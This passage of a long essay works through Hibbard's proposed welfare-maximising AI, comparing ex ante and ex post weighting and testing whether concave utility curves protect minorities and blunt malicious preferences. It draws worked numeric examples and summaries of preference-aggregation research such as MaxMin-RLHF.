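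Hibbard's AI could often face risks that everyone shares, such as a new technology that might either enrich humanity or destroy it. Ex post weighting would make the AI more cautious about those risks than the people it serves. Fleurbaey suspects that people who favour such caution are really worried about the generations that would never exist after a catastrophe, and he rules out that reason by counting future people in the population. Hibbard's formula counts only people alive now, so the extra caution may have the useful side effect of protecting later generations. But this protection would be crude, because the AI would be just as cautious about shared risks that posed no threat to them.

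### Respecting what everyone expects

With ex ante weighting, the AI would never override a shared preference for an option that gives everyone a higher expected utility. Ex ante weighting can also explain why a fair lottery matters. If only one of two people can have a prize, an ex post AI is indifferent between tossing a coin and handing the prize to one of them, since both score 1.00. An ex ante AI prefers the coin, by 1.41 to 1.00. Fleurbaey answers that if fair treatment matters, an outcome reached by a fair lottery should get different utilities from the same outcome reached without one.

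An AI that uses ex ante weighting can choose an option even when it is certain that it will regard the result as worse than the alternative. It prefers B, which leads to either (1, 0) or (0, 1), to A, which guarantees (0.49, 0.49), although both possible results of B score lower than A. In Fleurbaey's example, climate change will either benefit high latitudes and hurt low ones or do the reverse, and both distributions would be much worse than the present one. If everyone's chances balance out, an ex ante planner considers the change harmless, even though it knows it will eventually consider the result a disaster.

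This leads to inconsistency over time. Suppose the AI can give both people 0.49 for certain or toss the coin, and that after tossing it can still cancel the prize and give them 0.40 each:

1. Tossing the coin scores 1.41 and the sure 0.49 scores 1.40, so the AI tosses it.
2. The coin comes down in favour of one person. Their expected utilities are now 1 and 0, which score 1.00, while cancelling scores 1.26. The AI cancels.

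Both people end up with 0.40 when they could have had 0.49 for certain. An AI that foresaw its change of mind would take the 0.49 at the start, as the ex post AI does. *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto* (Gustafsson, 2021) argues that ex ante weighting has much the same fault as ex post weighting, because it can recommend a series of choices that worsens everyone's expectations.

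The economists Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal reply that the planner should calculate expected utilities once, at the relevant time, and stick to the result. In the example, the AI would honour the toss. This is sensible for a lottery with a clear beginning and end, but an AI that runs for decades has no obvious relevant time. If its designers chose the day they switched it on, the AI could, years later, leave someone at 0 because that person's prospects had once been good. That would defeat Hibbard's purpose of helping those who need it most.

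### The same choice in reinforcement learning

Multi-objective reinforcement learning trains an agent on several rewards at once. If there is one reward for each person, and $R_i$ is the total that person $i$ receives over a run, the designer can maximise either of two quantities:

$$\sum_i f(\mathbb{E}[R_i]) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i f(R_i)\Big]$$

Researchers call the criterion on the left scalarised expected returns, which corresponds to ex ante weighting, and the one on the right expected scalarised returns, which corresponds to ex post weighting. The ex ante criterion suits a system that serves the same people many times, if they care about their average result. The ex post criterion suits decisions that each person faces only once, such as a risky operation.

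The difference shrinks when many independent risks affect the same people. Suppose the AI chooses between A and B a hundred times and applies the square root to each person's average over the hundred rounds. Each person will probably win about half the tosses, so always choosing B scores about 1.41 under either criterion, against 1.40 for always choosing A. But the ex post agent now has to keep track of how many prizes each person has already had, because the value of giving them another depends on that number.

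Luck evening out over many tosses would not help Hibbard's agent, because it applies $f$ to people's ratings at each time step and then adds up the scores, discounting later ones. If people's ratings followed their current fortunes, each toss would still score 1.00 against 1.40, however many tosses there were. The agent therefore favours steady lives over varied ones, even for people who prefer variety.

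The language-model training methods described earlier also differ on this point. *GTAlign* applies its concave score to each answer and then averages over answers, which is ex post weighting. *MaxMin-RLHF* first averages each group's reward over many prompts and then maximises the lowest average, which is ex ante weighting. Under *MaxMin-RLHF*, a minority could get terrible answers to medical questions as long as good answers to other questions kept the group's average up.

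## Does the weighting protect minorities?

Hibbard wrote that his weighted average protects minorities to a degree that depends on the choice of $f$. Suppose everyone in a group of 100 has a utility of 0.6, and a change would raise 90 of them to 0.7 and lower the other 10 to 0.1.

An AI that maximises the plain sum would make the change, because the majority would gain 9 in total and the minority would lose 5. With a square-root curve, the gains add 5.6 to the total and the losses subtract 4.6, so the AI would still make the change. With a logarithm, the gains add 13.9 and the losses subtract 17.9, so the AI would leave everyone at 0.6.

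A concave curve can therefore be too weak to save the minority. How strong it has to be depends on the minority's size, as the break-even points for this change show:

| Curve | Gainers needed to outweigh one loser | Minority is safe if its share of the population is above |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 5 | 16.7% |
| Square root | 7.4 | 11.9% |
| Logarithm | 11.6 | 7.9% |
| $-1/u$ | 35 | 2.8% |
| Leximin | no number is enough | 0% |

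Replacing the plain sum with the logarithm extends protection to minorities that make up between 8 and 17 per cent of the population, but not to a group of 5 per cent. To protect a group of one person in a thousand, the designer would need a power curve with $\gamma$ of about 4.4. Power curves that steep fall to minus infinity at 0, which violates Hibbard's conditions. The exponential curve with $\lambda$ at 4.62 meets his conditions and protects minorities above 3.9 per cent.

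Under any curve that runs from 0 to 1, one person's ruin subtracts at most 1 from the total, so the gains of a large enough majority always outweigh it. With the square root, 17 people who rise from 0.6 to 0.7 outweigh one person who falls from 1 to 0. The smallest minorities are the most vulnerable to this tyranny of aggregation.

The weighting does more for a minority that loses repeatedly. Suppose the AI can make a change in five equal stages, each of which raises the majority by 0.02 and lowers the minority by 0.1. An AI that maximises the plain sum completes all five. Under a concave curve, the minority's loss counts for more at each stage because the minority is already worse off. With the square root, the AI stops after four stages, when the minority is at 0.2. With the logarithm, it stops after two, when the minority is at 0.4. This is an advantage because people who worry about majority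 rule worry most about groups that lose every vote.

### A prosperous minority

The same curves work against a minority that is better off than everyone else. Suppose 10 people have a utility of 0.9 and 90 have a utility of 0.40, and a change would lower the 10 to 0.6 and raise the 90 to 0.42. An AI that maximises the plain sum would refuse, because the minority would lose 3.0 in total and the majority would gain only 1.8. With the square root, the loss is 1.74 and the gain is 1.41, so the AI would still refuse. With the logarithm, the loss is 4.05 and the gain is 4.39, so it would make the change. An AI following leximin would also make the change, because it raises the lowest utility.

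The logarithm protects the minority from the majority when everyone starts at 0.6, but allows the majority to gain at the minority's expense when the minority starts at 0.9. The plain sum gives the opposite result in each case. $f$ protects people who are badly off, or who would become badly off, however many of them there are. If a minority is the richest group in its country, the weighting makes its losses count for less than they would in the plain sum. In the 0.9 case, the logarithm counts each unit the minority loses only 55 per cent as much as each unit the majority gains.

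A power curve with $\gamma = 0.8$ protects the minority in both examples, but only because of the particular numbers. If the majority went from 0.20 to 0.22 instead of from 0.40 to 0.42, neither that curve nor the square root would protect the prosperous minority.

Sacrificing the prosperous minority may not be a mistake. Its members would still be better off than everyone else, and many people would approve if the change were a tax. Hibbard compared his function to progressive taxation. A rule that protected minorities as such would also protect some that don't deserve it, such as the privileged minority that ruled a much poorer majority in South Africa under apartheid.

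The ratings could be the same under a tax as they would be if the majority seized the shops of a successful immigrant community. In 1972, Idi Amin expelled Uganda's Asian minority, which owned much of the country's commerce, and gave many of its businesses to his supporters. To treat a tax and a seizure differently, the AI would need to consider how the money changed hands, but Hibbard's formula uses only the ratings.

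### Training a model for the worst-off group

Nobody has built Hibbard's AI, but researchers have tried related rules on language models, where a minority is usually a group that supplies few of the training comparisons. *MaxMin-RLHF* first measured how badly ordinary training serves such a group. It used GPT-4 to simulate annotators from two groups with different tastes, and trained a single reward model on all their comparisons. When the groups were the same size, the model predicted their choices with 67 and 70 per cent accuracy. When one group was twice as large, accuracy for the smaller group fell to 49 per cent, about as good as guessing. At ten to one it fell to 42 per cent, so the model more often than not favoured the answer that the minority had rejected.

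*MaxMin-RLHF* instead trains one reward model per group and maximises the reward of whichever group scores lowest. In a small test, GPT-2 wrote film reviews for a population in which 80 per cent wanted a positive tone and 20 per cent wanted brevity. Training with a single reward model made the reviews positive but long-winded, while the new method made them positive and short. This was an easy case, because the majority barely cared about length and the minority barely cared about tone, so the model could please both groups.

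A larger test used Tulu2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, and three pairs of simulated groups. For each of 50 prompts, GPT-4 compared each trained model's answer with the original model's, judging by each group's preferences. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won, first for the majority and then for the minority.

| Training | First pair | Second pair | Third pair |
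|---|---|---|---|
| *MaxMin-RLHF* | 57.5 / 60.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 57.8 / 55.6 |
| Single reward, equal groups | 56.0 / 52.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 |
| Single reward, ten to one | 55.1 / 45.1 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

When the majority outnumbered the minority ten to one, ordinary single-reward training left the minority with worse answers than the original model gave. *MaxMin-RLHF* avoided this with almost no loss for the majority. In a few comparisons at other ratios, the majority did about one percentage point worse than under single-reward training, a difference of only half an answer on 50 prompts.

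However, this comparison overstates the method's benefit. Its reward models appear to have been trained on evenly divided groups, so the middle row is the fairer baseline, and against it the second group gained between 2 and 8 points. The test also changed two things at once, keeping the groups' rewards separate and maximising the lowest. A concave average of the separate rewards might have done just as well.

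A deeper problem is that maximin has to compare the groups' levels of reward, which pairwise choices don't reveal. In the standard model of such choices, the chance that someone prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If a designer adds 10 to every reward for one group, the model predicts the same choices, but that group may stop being the worst off. The method therefore depends on a convention for each group's zero point. *Population-Robust Feature Selection via Generalized Welfare Optimization* (2026), which uses a weighted power mean to balance several populations in a prediction task, states the general requirement that utilities be comparable between populations with different baselines. Hibbard met that requirement by stipulating a common scale.

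Zhong and colleagues compare three objectives for training on several groups' preferences: the sum of the groups' rewards, the lowest reward, and the product of the rewards, known as the Nash objective. The product is the closest to Hibbard's formula, since maximizing it is equivalent to applying a logarithmic curve to each group's reward and maximizing the sum. Their method assumes that each comparison is labeled with the group it came from, and that the groups' preferences share some structure, so that one group's data helps estimate another's preferences.

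The method then considers every reward model that fits each group's data reasonably well, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across those models. This caution should matter most for small groups, whose few comparisons leave many models plausible. Zhong and colleagues prove limits on how far the chosen policy can fall short of the best one, given enough data of the right kind. Their proofs assume that annotators answer honestly.

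Zhong and colleagues also credit Bakker and colleagues with using the power family in 2022 to fine-tune language models towards consensus among people with different preferences. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) applies the same family to generative AI tools, scoring them by the utilities users end up with. Developers have not adopted any of these methods as standard. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says these methods make the aggregation rule more explicit, but that some of their connections to social choice theory are not yet settled practice.

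### Separate weights for groups and for low utility

*Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of the difference between helping a group and helping the worst off. Human feedback is expensive, so developers often let an AI guess which of two answers a person would prefer, and its guesses are more accurate for some people than for others. A developer who can afford to ask humans about 20 per cent of the comparisons has to decide whom to ask about which ones.

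Ding and colleagues define a person's utility $U_i$ as how accurately the training labels represent that person's preferences. Their method repeatedly picks the question that would most increase a weighted sum. With $\gamma$ as the strength of priority, as in the power family above, the sum is

$$\sum_i w_i\,\frac{(U_i+0.5)^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}$$

The formula has two controls. Raising $\gamma$ favours anyone whose preferences the labels represent badly, while raising $w_i$ favours particular people regardless of how well the labels represent them. The researchers compared $\gamma = 0$ with $\gamma = 6$, and equal weights with double weights for a target group, a randomly chosen tenth of the population. The people were simulated personas from four regional collections.

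Doubling the target group's weight, with $\gamma$ at 0, raised the accuracy of its labels by 9 to 10 percentage points. That group, a tenth of the population, then received more than a third of the questions. Accuracy fell on average and for the worst-represented tenth. Raising $\gamma$ to 6 while keeping the double weights raised accuracy for the worst-represented tenth by 1.2 to 1.5 points and lowered it for the target group. The two kinds of priority therefore directed a shared budget toward different groups, as they should when the favoured group is not the worst off.

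The curve on its own did very little. With equal weights, raising $\gamma$ from 0 to 6 improved accuracy for the worst-represented tenth by at most 0.3 points. Before any questions were asked, accuracy in one collection was about 82 per cent on average and 77 per cent for the worst-represented tenth. The formula adds 0.5 to each, which brings them so close in relative terms that even $\gamma = 6$ gives someone in the bottom tenth only about 1.25 times the weight of an average person. By contrast, membership of the target group doubled a person's weight. A concave curve can't do much for people who are only slightly worse off than everyone else, even if they are a minority that the system consistently serves worst.

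The researchers then trained language models on the resulting labels. In the two collections where they varied the controls for whose errors counted most, the setting changed each measure of how well the model predicted people's preferences by at most 0.13 percentage points. Using their method, rather than random selection, to choose the questions that identified wrong labels had a larger effect, improving the same measures by at least 0.37 points.

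### Harm as a fall below a baseline

A prosperous minority may care less about its rank than about whether the AI makes it worse off. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure this directly. They describe each person $n$ by a list of numbers $\theta_n$, which records how much that person cares about each feature of an outcome. They describe a trained system by a matching list $\psi$, its impact, which records how much of each feature its choices deliver compared with choosing at random. A person's welfare is the product of the two:

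$$U_n = \theta_n^{\top}\psi$$

Someone with welfare below 0 would be better off if the system tossed a coin. The set of achievable impacts is convex, meaning it includes every mixture of its members. Finding the impact with the highest total welfare is therefore a linear optimisation problem, even with limits on how much anyone may lose.

The researchers estimated people's preferences from four sets of real choices: which patient should get a kidney, which recipient should get donated food, whom a vehicle should spare in a trolley problem, and which of two answers from a language model is better. From the last set, Community Alignment, they used data from 2,387 annotators who had each made at least 20 choices. Some of these annotators had negative welfare under the utilitarian optimum, and some did under standard RLHF.

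In the researchers' model, standard RLHF has the same average effect as picking a random annotator for each question and following that person's choice. If most others oppose a person's views, the random annotator will decide against that person more often than a coin toss would, even though everyone has an equal chance of being picked.

How much a minority needed protection also varied with the subject. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on which features counted in someone's favour but differed over how much. In the trolley problems and Community Alignment, they disagreed about whether a feature counted for or against, so one person's gain was more often another's loss.

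Wojtowicz and colleagues then set a floor that no annotator's welfare could fall below, and maximised total welfare within that limit. The floor removed the serious harms but lowered average welfare, and the loss grew as the floor rose towards 0. A few annotators accounted for most of the loss. Removing one of them from the population would have allowed the system to serve everyone else much better, so the floor has a milder version of leximin's problem with the person whom nothing can satisfy.

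The floor works by reweighting people. The best policy that respects it also maximises a weighted sum in which person $n$ has weight $w_n + \eta_n$. The extra weight $\eta_n$ is zero for anyone whose welfare is above the floor, and large enough to bring anyone who would otherwise fall below the floor up to it. Hibbard's curve $f$ also reweights people. If an AI maximises the sum of $f(U_n)$ over a convex set, its choice also maximises a weighted sum with weights $f'(U_n)$, the slope of the curve at each person's level.

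A curve gives some extra weight to everyone who is worse off than someone else, up to a limit set by its slope, whereas a floor gives unlimited help to a few people and none to most. The study did not test a concave curve, so its results don't show how much harm a given $f$ would have prevented. Some of its welfare numbers are negative, so a power curve could not be applied to them, but an exponential curve could.

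Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, use a different baseline, how well people would do without the AI. In their model, an algorithm narrows a long list of options to a short list, as a film service does, and each person picks from the short list, sometimes making mistakes. The algorithm achieves what they call uplift if every type of person does better with it than alone.

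One example is a population in which 99 per cent have one set of preferences and 1 per cent have completely different ones. An algorithm that maximises total welfare fits its list to the 99 per cent and leaves the 1 per cent worse off than if the algorithm did not exist. A concave curve would change this only if it counted each loss to the 1 per cent at least 99 times as much as each gain to the majority.

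Requiring uplift need not reduce welfare much. Song and colleagues simulated people who differed only in how they ranked their three favourites out of six options. The requirement reduced welfare most when most people had similar tastes, and even then the best achievable welfare fell only from 0.989 to 0.954. Sometimes the algorithm can achieve uplift by adding a little randomness to its list. An unusual option that appears now and then helps the few people who want it, while everyone else can usually ignore it. But if people's favourites differ too much to fit on one list, no algorithm can benefit everyone.

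The researchers also used about 5,000 people's rankings of sushi, and the algorithm had to choose three of five kinds to offer. Under most assumptions about how often people make mistakes, the algorithm that maximised total welfare benefited far fewer people than one designed to benefit as many as possible. An algorithm that followed the most common ranking did fairly well on both total welfare and the number of people who benefited, so a rule that ignores minorities can sometimes suit more people than a utilitarian one.

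Baselines of this kind protect a prosperous minority as well as a poor one. If nobody could fall below their present utility, the 10 people at 0.9 would be protected. But the same rule would also block a fair tax on them, and it would let a ruling minority keep its privileges.

### Who counts as a group

Rules that protect groups need a list of those groups. Zhong and colleagues take the list and each group's weight as given. *MaxMin-RLHF* groups people by their choices. It assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts that person's answers, retrains the models, and repeats. In the tests, this sorted everyone correctly within four rounds, but the researchers had set the number of groups to two, which was the correct number. With the same setting, a small third group would probably end up inside one of the others, where its preferences would again count as noise.

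Smaller groups would describe people more accurately, but each would have less data. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) compares methods for learning what several users want from a robot, and scores the methods by average utility, the Nash product and the average utility of the worst-off 30 per cent. When each user gave little feedback, grouping people with similar preferences could produce higher welfare than learning each person's preferences separately.

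People also belong to several groups at once, for instance by age, sex and religion. With ten overlapping groups there are up to 1,024 combinations, most of them too small to learn from. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) addresses this problem with an algorithm that keeps one policy for each named group. The algorithm blends the policies of all the groups a person belongs to, and updates each of those policies after the person makes a choice.

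They tested it on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with six overlapping groups: everyone, and groups defined by age, gender, coffee expertise, having children and working from home. For each group, they divided the welfare that its own best fixed mixture of coffees would give by the welfare it actually got, so 1 means that the group did as well as it could have with a fixed mixture. The worst group's figure averaged 1.08 under their method. It was 1.28 under Nash learning from human feedback, which trains one policy for everyone by looking for answers that no alternative beats in head-to-head choices. (Despite its name, that method does not maximise the Nash product.)

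Serving the coffees at random gave 1.12. The methods that learned a single policy for the whole population raised average welfare above the random level but left several groups below it, so the worst-served group would have done better with random serving.

This solution works because different people can drink different coffees. Hibbard's AI chooses one future for everybody, so it can't avoid conflicts this way. The guarantee also covers only the groups on the list, and is weaker for smaller groups. For a given total number of users, the margin of error for a group that makes up 1 per cent of the population is about ten times as large as for the whole population.

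Prioritising some groups can harm those left out. *Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) studied AI systems that follow written requests from health workers when allocating scarce help, for example in a public health programme. When an earlier system followed a request to prioritise people with low incomes, highly educated people got less help, though the request had not mentioned them.

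Verma and colleagues' own system scores each possible policy by how well it satisfies each part of the request, then combines the scores with a power mean. The user can choose the sum, the product or the minimum. Each score represents a part of the request rather than a person, so even the minimum doesn't protect a group that the request leaves out, unless the user adds an instruction to prevent side effects on that group.

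Group averages also hide badly off people inside a well-off group. Suppose group A has 90 members with a utility of 0.8 and 10 with 0.1, for an average of 0.73, and group B has 100 members with 0.5. A change would raise everyone in B to 0.51 and lower A's ten worst-off members to 0. An AI would make this change if it maximised the worst group's average or the sum of the square roots of the two averages. The change leaves the sum of everyone's utilities the same, so an AI maximising that sum would have no reason to make it. Both group rules are therefore worse for these ten people than a rule that gives no priority to the badly off.

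An AI that added the square roots of individual utilities would refuse, by 3.16 to 0.70. Hibbard's formula is of this kind, which is an advantage over most systems researchers have trained. But the AI needs an accurate rating from every modelled person, and a model that learns from many people tends to be least accurate about the unusual ones. If someone's utility is 0.1 and the AI mistakes them for an ordinary person at 0.5, a square-root curve gives them less than half the weight they should have.

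## Does the weighting blunt malicious preferences?

Most of the majorities in the previous section wanted something ordinary, such as money or answers that suited them, and the minority's loss was a side effect. In 2019 Hibbard also offered his concave function as a response to "evil human intentions", where people want the harm itself.

A malicious preference is a preference for another person's harm for its own sake, and "hater" here means someone who has one. Two candidates for the same job may each hope that the other fails, but neither is a hater if both would be happy for the employer to create a second post. Envy comes closer to malice, since an envious man minds his neighbour's success, but unlike a hater, he would usually stop minding if he caught up. People who want a thief punished may hope to deter theft, and most of them would stop wanting the punishment if they learned that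 the accused was innocent.

A malicious and an innocent preference can favour the same policy. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) discusses the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's example of a law school that excludes black applicants. A white applicant might favour the exclusion because it improves his own chances, or because he despises black people. If he rated the outcome equally highly in both cases, Hibbard's AI would treat the two motives alike.

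Revenge is harder to classify. The economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter found in 2000 that people playing laboratory games would pay to punish uncooperative players they would never meet again. The punishers couldn't have hoped for better treatment later, so they seem to have wanted the punishment for its own sake, though only for people they thought deserved it. But a man who sets out to ruin his former wife's life probably thinks she deserves it too.

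Some people want to hurt others who have done nothing to them. For example, strangers on the internet send flashing images to people with epilepsy, hoping to cause a seizure. In surveys, a substantial number of respondents agree with statements such as "I have hurt people for my own enjoyment". These surveys need some caution, because sadism questionnaires also ask whether watching a fist-fight is exciting, and someone could say yes without wishing anyone harm. Better evidence comes from a 2013 study by Erin Buckels, Daniel Jones and Delroy Paulhus, in which people who scored high on sadism were willing to do extra work for the chance to hurt an innocent person.

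Prejudice often involves less malice than this. Chang quotes the philosopher Bernard Williams, who imagined a majority so prejudiced that they find even knowing about a minority's presence "very disagreeable". They want the minority gone, but might not care whether its members suffer. The calculations below also apply to this majority, because they depend only on how much the majority's ratings would rise.

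### How many haters it takes

Suppose that harming one victim would lower that person's utility from $v_0$ to $v_1$ and raise each of $N$ haters from $h_0$ to $h_1$, while everyone else stays the same. An AI that maximises the sum of $f(u)$ goes ahead if the haters' combined gain is larger than the victim's loss, which means that

$$N > \frac{f(v_0)-f(v_1)}{f(h_1)-f(h_0)}$$

If there are several victims, $N$ is the number of haters per victim.

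First suppose the haters are contented people who would rise from 0.80 to 0.85, and the victim would fall from 0.50 to 0.05. Under the plain sum, the threshold is 0.45 divided by 0.05, or 9, so ten haters are enough to outweigh the victim's loss. With a square-root curve, the victim's loss is 0.484 and each hater's gain is 0.0275, which gives a threshold of 17.6. The second column of the table shows the thresholds for steeper curves.

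| Curve | Contented haters (0.80 to 0.85), victim falls from 0.50 to 0.05 | Miserable haters (0.10 to 0.15), victim falls from 0.50 to 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 9 | 6 |
| Square root | 17.6 | 3.7 |
| Logarithm | 38 | 2.3 |
| $-1/u$ | 245 | 0.9 |
| Leximin | no number is enough | a single hater is enough |

Hibbard's claim holds for contented haters. The curve shrinks their gains and magnifies the victim's loss, and a steeper curve does more of both. But every threshold in the column except leximin's is finite, and a mob of 300 would exceed all the finite ones. Harsanyi accepted that, in a sum of utilities, haters always win if they outnumber victims by a large enough ratio. Chang adds that discounting hatred still leaves some ratio at which the haters win, and a concave curve only discounts the gains of contented haters.

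The philosopher R. M. Hare thought such cases were too far-fetched to count against a moral theory, since no actual Nazi's hatred was intense enough to outweigh the suffering of his victims. Hibbard's scale already deals with extreme intensity, because no person can add more than 1 to the sum. But as Chang points out, the hatred doesn't have to be intense if there are enough haters and few enough victims.

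Chang also thinks that critics can use less exotic cases, such as racial segregation, immigration restrictions and laws against homosexuals, where prejudice might decide a close case. Suppose a discriminatory law would lower each member of a minority from 0.50 to 0.45 and raise each prejudiced person from 0.80 to 0.81. The AI would pass the law if the number of prejudiced people per victim exceeded 5 under the plain sum, 6.5 with the square root, 8.5 with the logarithm or 14.4 with $-1/u$. If the minority makes up 5 per cent of the population and half of everyone else is prejudiced, there are 9.5 prejudiced people per victim, so the law would pass under every rule except $-1/u$. The curve gives much less protection here than in the first example because the victims don't fall far enough for it to magnify their losses much.

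### When the haters are miserable

Now suppose that the haters are badly off and would rise from 0.10 to 0.15, while the victim would fall from 0.50 to 0.20. The third column of the table shows that stronger weighting makes this harm easier to justify. An AI that maximises the plain sum would harm the victim if there were at least seven haters, while one with a square-root curve would do so for four. With $-1/u$, one hater's gain of 0.05 outweighs the victim's loss of 0.30. Leximin also permits the harm for a single hater, because it raises the lowest utility from 0.10 to 0.15.

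The threshold can be split into two parts to show why the order reverses:

$$\frac{f(v_0)-f(v_1)}{f(h_1)-f(h_0)} = \frac{v_0-v_1}{h_1-h_0} \times \frac{\text{average slope of } f \text{ from } v_1 \text{ to } v_0}{\text{average slope of } f \text{ from } h_0 \text{ to } h_1}$$

The first fraction is the threshold under the plain sum, and the second is the effect of the weighting. A strictly concave curve is steeper at lower levels, so if the victim ends up no lower than the haters at their best, every such curve makes the second fraction less than 1 and favours the haters. If the victim starts no higher than the haters at their worst, every such curve favours the victim. Neither result depends on what the haters want.

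The two columns of the table also differ in how far the victim falls. If the haters are miserable but the victim falls to 0.05, as in the first example, the threshold is 9 under the plain sum, 6.8 with the square root, 5.7 with the logarithm and 5.4 with $-1/u$. It then rises again for steeper curves, reaching 11.4 in the power family at $\gamma = 4$. So even when the haters are miserable, very steep curves make it hard to push a victim below the level at which the haters started, and leximin forbids it. Above that level, however, the victim has very little protection.

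In the earlier case of people who want their neighbours enslaved, if one neighbour would fall from 0.50 to 0, the threshold under the plain sum is 10 whether the would-be masters are contented or miserable. With a square-root curve, it is 25.7 if they are contented and 9.9 if they are miserable. The extra weight for miserable masters almost exactly cancels the extra weight for their victim, so the curve protects the neighbour no better than the plain sum. The logarithm and $-1/u$ would rule out the enslavement at any ratio, but Hibbard's conditions exclude them.

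A prioritarian might answer that priority for the worse off is supposed to produce these numbers. If the miserable men were hungry and the AI were taking food from someone at 0.50 to feed them, many people would approve of a low threshold. The objection is that the weighting treats the pleasure of hurting someone the same way it treats relief from hunger.

### Sen's torturer

In 1979, the economist Amartya Sen turned this objection into an argument against welfarism, the view that how good an outcome is depends only on how well off people are in it. In Chang's account, Sen imagines a society of one rich and one poor person, and two ways of making the poor one better off at the rich one's expense. In one, an egalitarian government gives some of the rich person's wealth to the poor one. In the other, the government lets the poor person, who is a sadist, torture the rich one. Sen stipulates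 that each person has the same utility after the torture as after the transfer, so a welfarist must consider the two outcomes equally good.

Suppose the poor person rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and the rich person falls from 0.9 to 0.7. The total rises from 1.1 to 1.2, so the plain sum favours both the transfer and the torture, as do every concave weighting and leximin. A different curve cannot help, because any rule that uses only the utilities gets the same input in both cases.

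Weighting can even lead an AI to choose torture that it would reject if it maximised the plain sum. Suppose the torture raises the poor person from 0.2 to 0.4 and lowers the rich one from 0.9 to 0.6. The plain sum falls from 1.1 to 1.0, so an AI that maximised it would reject the torture. With a square-root curve, the total rises from 1.396 to 1.407, so the AI would choose it. A designer who chose the curve so that the AI would accept a transfer to the poor that lowered the plain sum this much would also have made it accept the torture.

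In *The Problem of Unauthorized Welfare*, Vallentyne (1991) likewise argues that suspect sources of welfare are a problem for every theory based on welfare, including maximin and the view that welfare should be as equal as possible. In his example, Robert chooses music for himself and Maria. He likes disco and opera equally, she likes only disco, and he enjoys making her listen to music she dislikes. Disco gives each of them 60 units of welfare, while opera gives him 120 and her 0. The totals are equal, so a utilitarian has no objection to the opera.

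On these numbers, disco ranks above opera under any strictly concave curve and under maximin, but only because Robert starts out as well off as Maria. If disco gave him 20 and her 90, and opera gave him 50 and her 60, the totals would again be equal, but opera would rank higher under the same rules.

Some philosophers defend the welfarist verdict on malicious pleasure and try to explain why it seems wrong. Bramble's *Welfarism* describes Irwin Goldstein's view that malicious pleasure is good for the person who feels it, and that we think otherwise because we confuse the value of the pleasure with the badness of the character behind it. That may be right about a sadist who only daydreams, but it does little to defend the verdict in Sen's case, where the government allows the torture because of the sadist's pleasure.

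A welfarist can also hold that malicious pleasure is worth less to the sadist than other pleasures. Bramble attributes a similar view to Fred Feldman, who suggests that pleasure in ugly or false things may be less good for the person who has it. This answers Sen's example by denying that the utilities are equal. If sadistic pleasure counted for half as much, the threshold under the plain sum would rise from 9 contented haters to 18, but a larger crowd would still prevail. Hibbard's AI could apply this correction only if it had information about the source of each rating.

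Ng's *Welfarism* (1981) defends the view against Sen by arguing that banning torture itself promotes welfare. A society that permitted torture whenever a welfare calculation supported it would become crueller and less harmonious, so people do better in the long run if they treat the ban as firm. This is a good reason for human governments to ban torture, since they often misjudge consequences and are tempted to make exceptions. The argument is weaker for an AI that forecasts whole futures, including the effects on people's attitudes. If the AI predicted that a particular act of torture would have no such effects, the formula would give it no reason to obey the ban.

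Severe torture would nearly always show up in the utilities. A victim would probably fall much further than 0.7, so a planner would distinguish torture from taxation without asking about motives. But a brief humiliation and a heavy tax could easily get the same rating, and someone who thinks they are morally different cannot express that difference through any choice of $f$.

### The cost of looking beyond utilities

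What Bramble calls pure welfarism compares outcomes only by people's levels of well-being. Impure welfarism can also include other facts about well-being, such as its distribution, the kind of pleasure someone feels or whether they deserve to be happy. Concave weighting and leximin account for distribution but not for the source of anyone's utility. An impure welfarist can go further and say that a sadist's pleasure adds less value to an outcome, or none.

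The main argument against using anything besides people's utilities comes from the legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell. They claim that any rule that does so must sometimes choose an option that everyone likes less. If they are right, critics of welfarism have to accept sometimes making everyone worse off for the sake of a principle.

Chang disputes this, arguing that a theory can include several principles and rank unanimous preference first. Fairness would then matter only when people disagree, as in Sen's example, where the victim objects. Chang admits that the resulting social welfare functions violate some conditions that theorists often impose, but considers those conditions too restrictive. Hibbard's designers could not rely much on unanimity anyway, because their agent already overrides it when outcomes are uncertain.

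### Are haters ever the worst off?

A defender of the weighting might say that the miserable haters in the table are unusual, because people who persecute others tend to be more powerful than their victims, and often richer. Where that is true, the curve protects the victims, and a steeper curve protects them more.

Leximin favours the haters only if they are the worst-off people affected. A concave curve favours them whenever they are worse off than their victims, which is much more common. One example is a poor majority that hates a prosperous minority. Misery may also encourage cruelty in individuals, since children who enjoy torturing animals are often victims of abuse.

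Hibbard's ratings make the problem worse, because people rate whole futures, not just their own lives. A healthy, wealthy man who cannot bear to share his country with a minority might rate the present at 0.10. The formula would count him among the worst off, although his only complaint is that the minority lives freely in his country.

For him, a designer has a good answer. The man's unmet hatred lowers his rating but may do little to his well-being. Ng (1990), in *Welfarism and Utilitarianism*, argues that when the two come apart, a social welfare function should count a person's welfare, which he defines as happiness, instead of their preferences. He describes his own preferences with the formula

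$$u_k = w_k + a\sum_{i \neq k} w_i, \qquad 0 < a < 1$$

in which $w_k$ is his own welfare, the sum is everyone else's, and $a$ is how much he cares about other people. Since the social welfare function already counts the others' welfare in full, he doesn't want it to count his concern for them as well. Hatred can be represented in the same way by giving the victim's welfare a negative $a$, and Ng's reasoning would remove that term too.

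This would make a large difference for haters who get little happiness from the harm. Suppose the harm would raise a contented hater's rating from 0.80 to 0.85, but his happiness only from 0.80 to 0.81. With a square-root curve, the threshold in the first example would rise from 17.6 to 87. If he would get no pleasure from the harm, perhaps because he would never hear of it, no number of people like him could justify it. The wealthy man who rated the present at 0.10 would count as well off, so he would lose his extra weight too.

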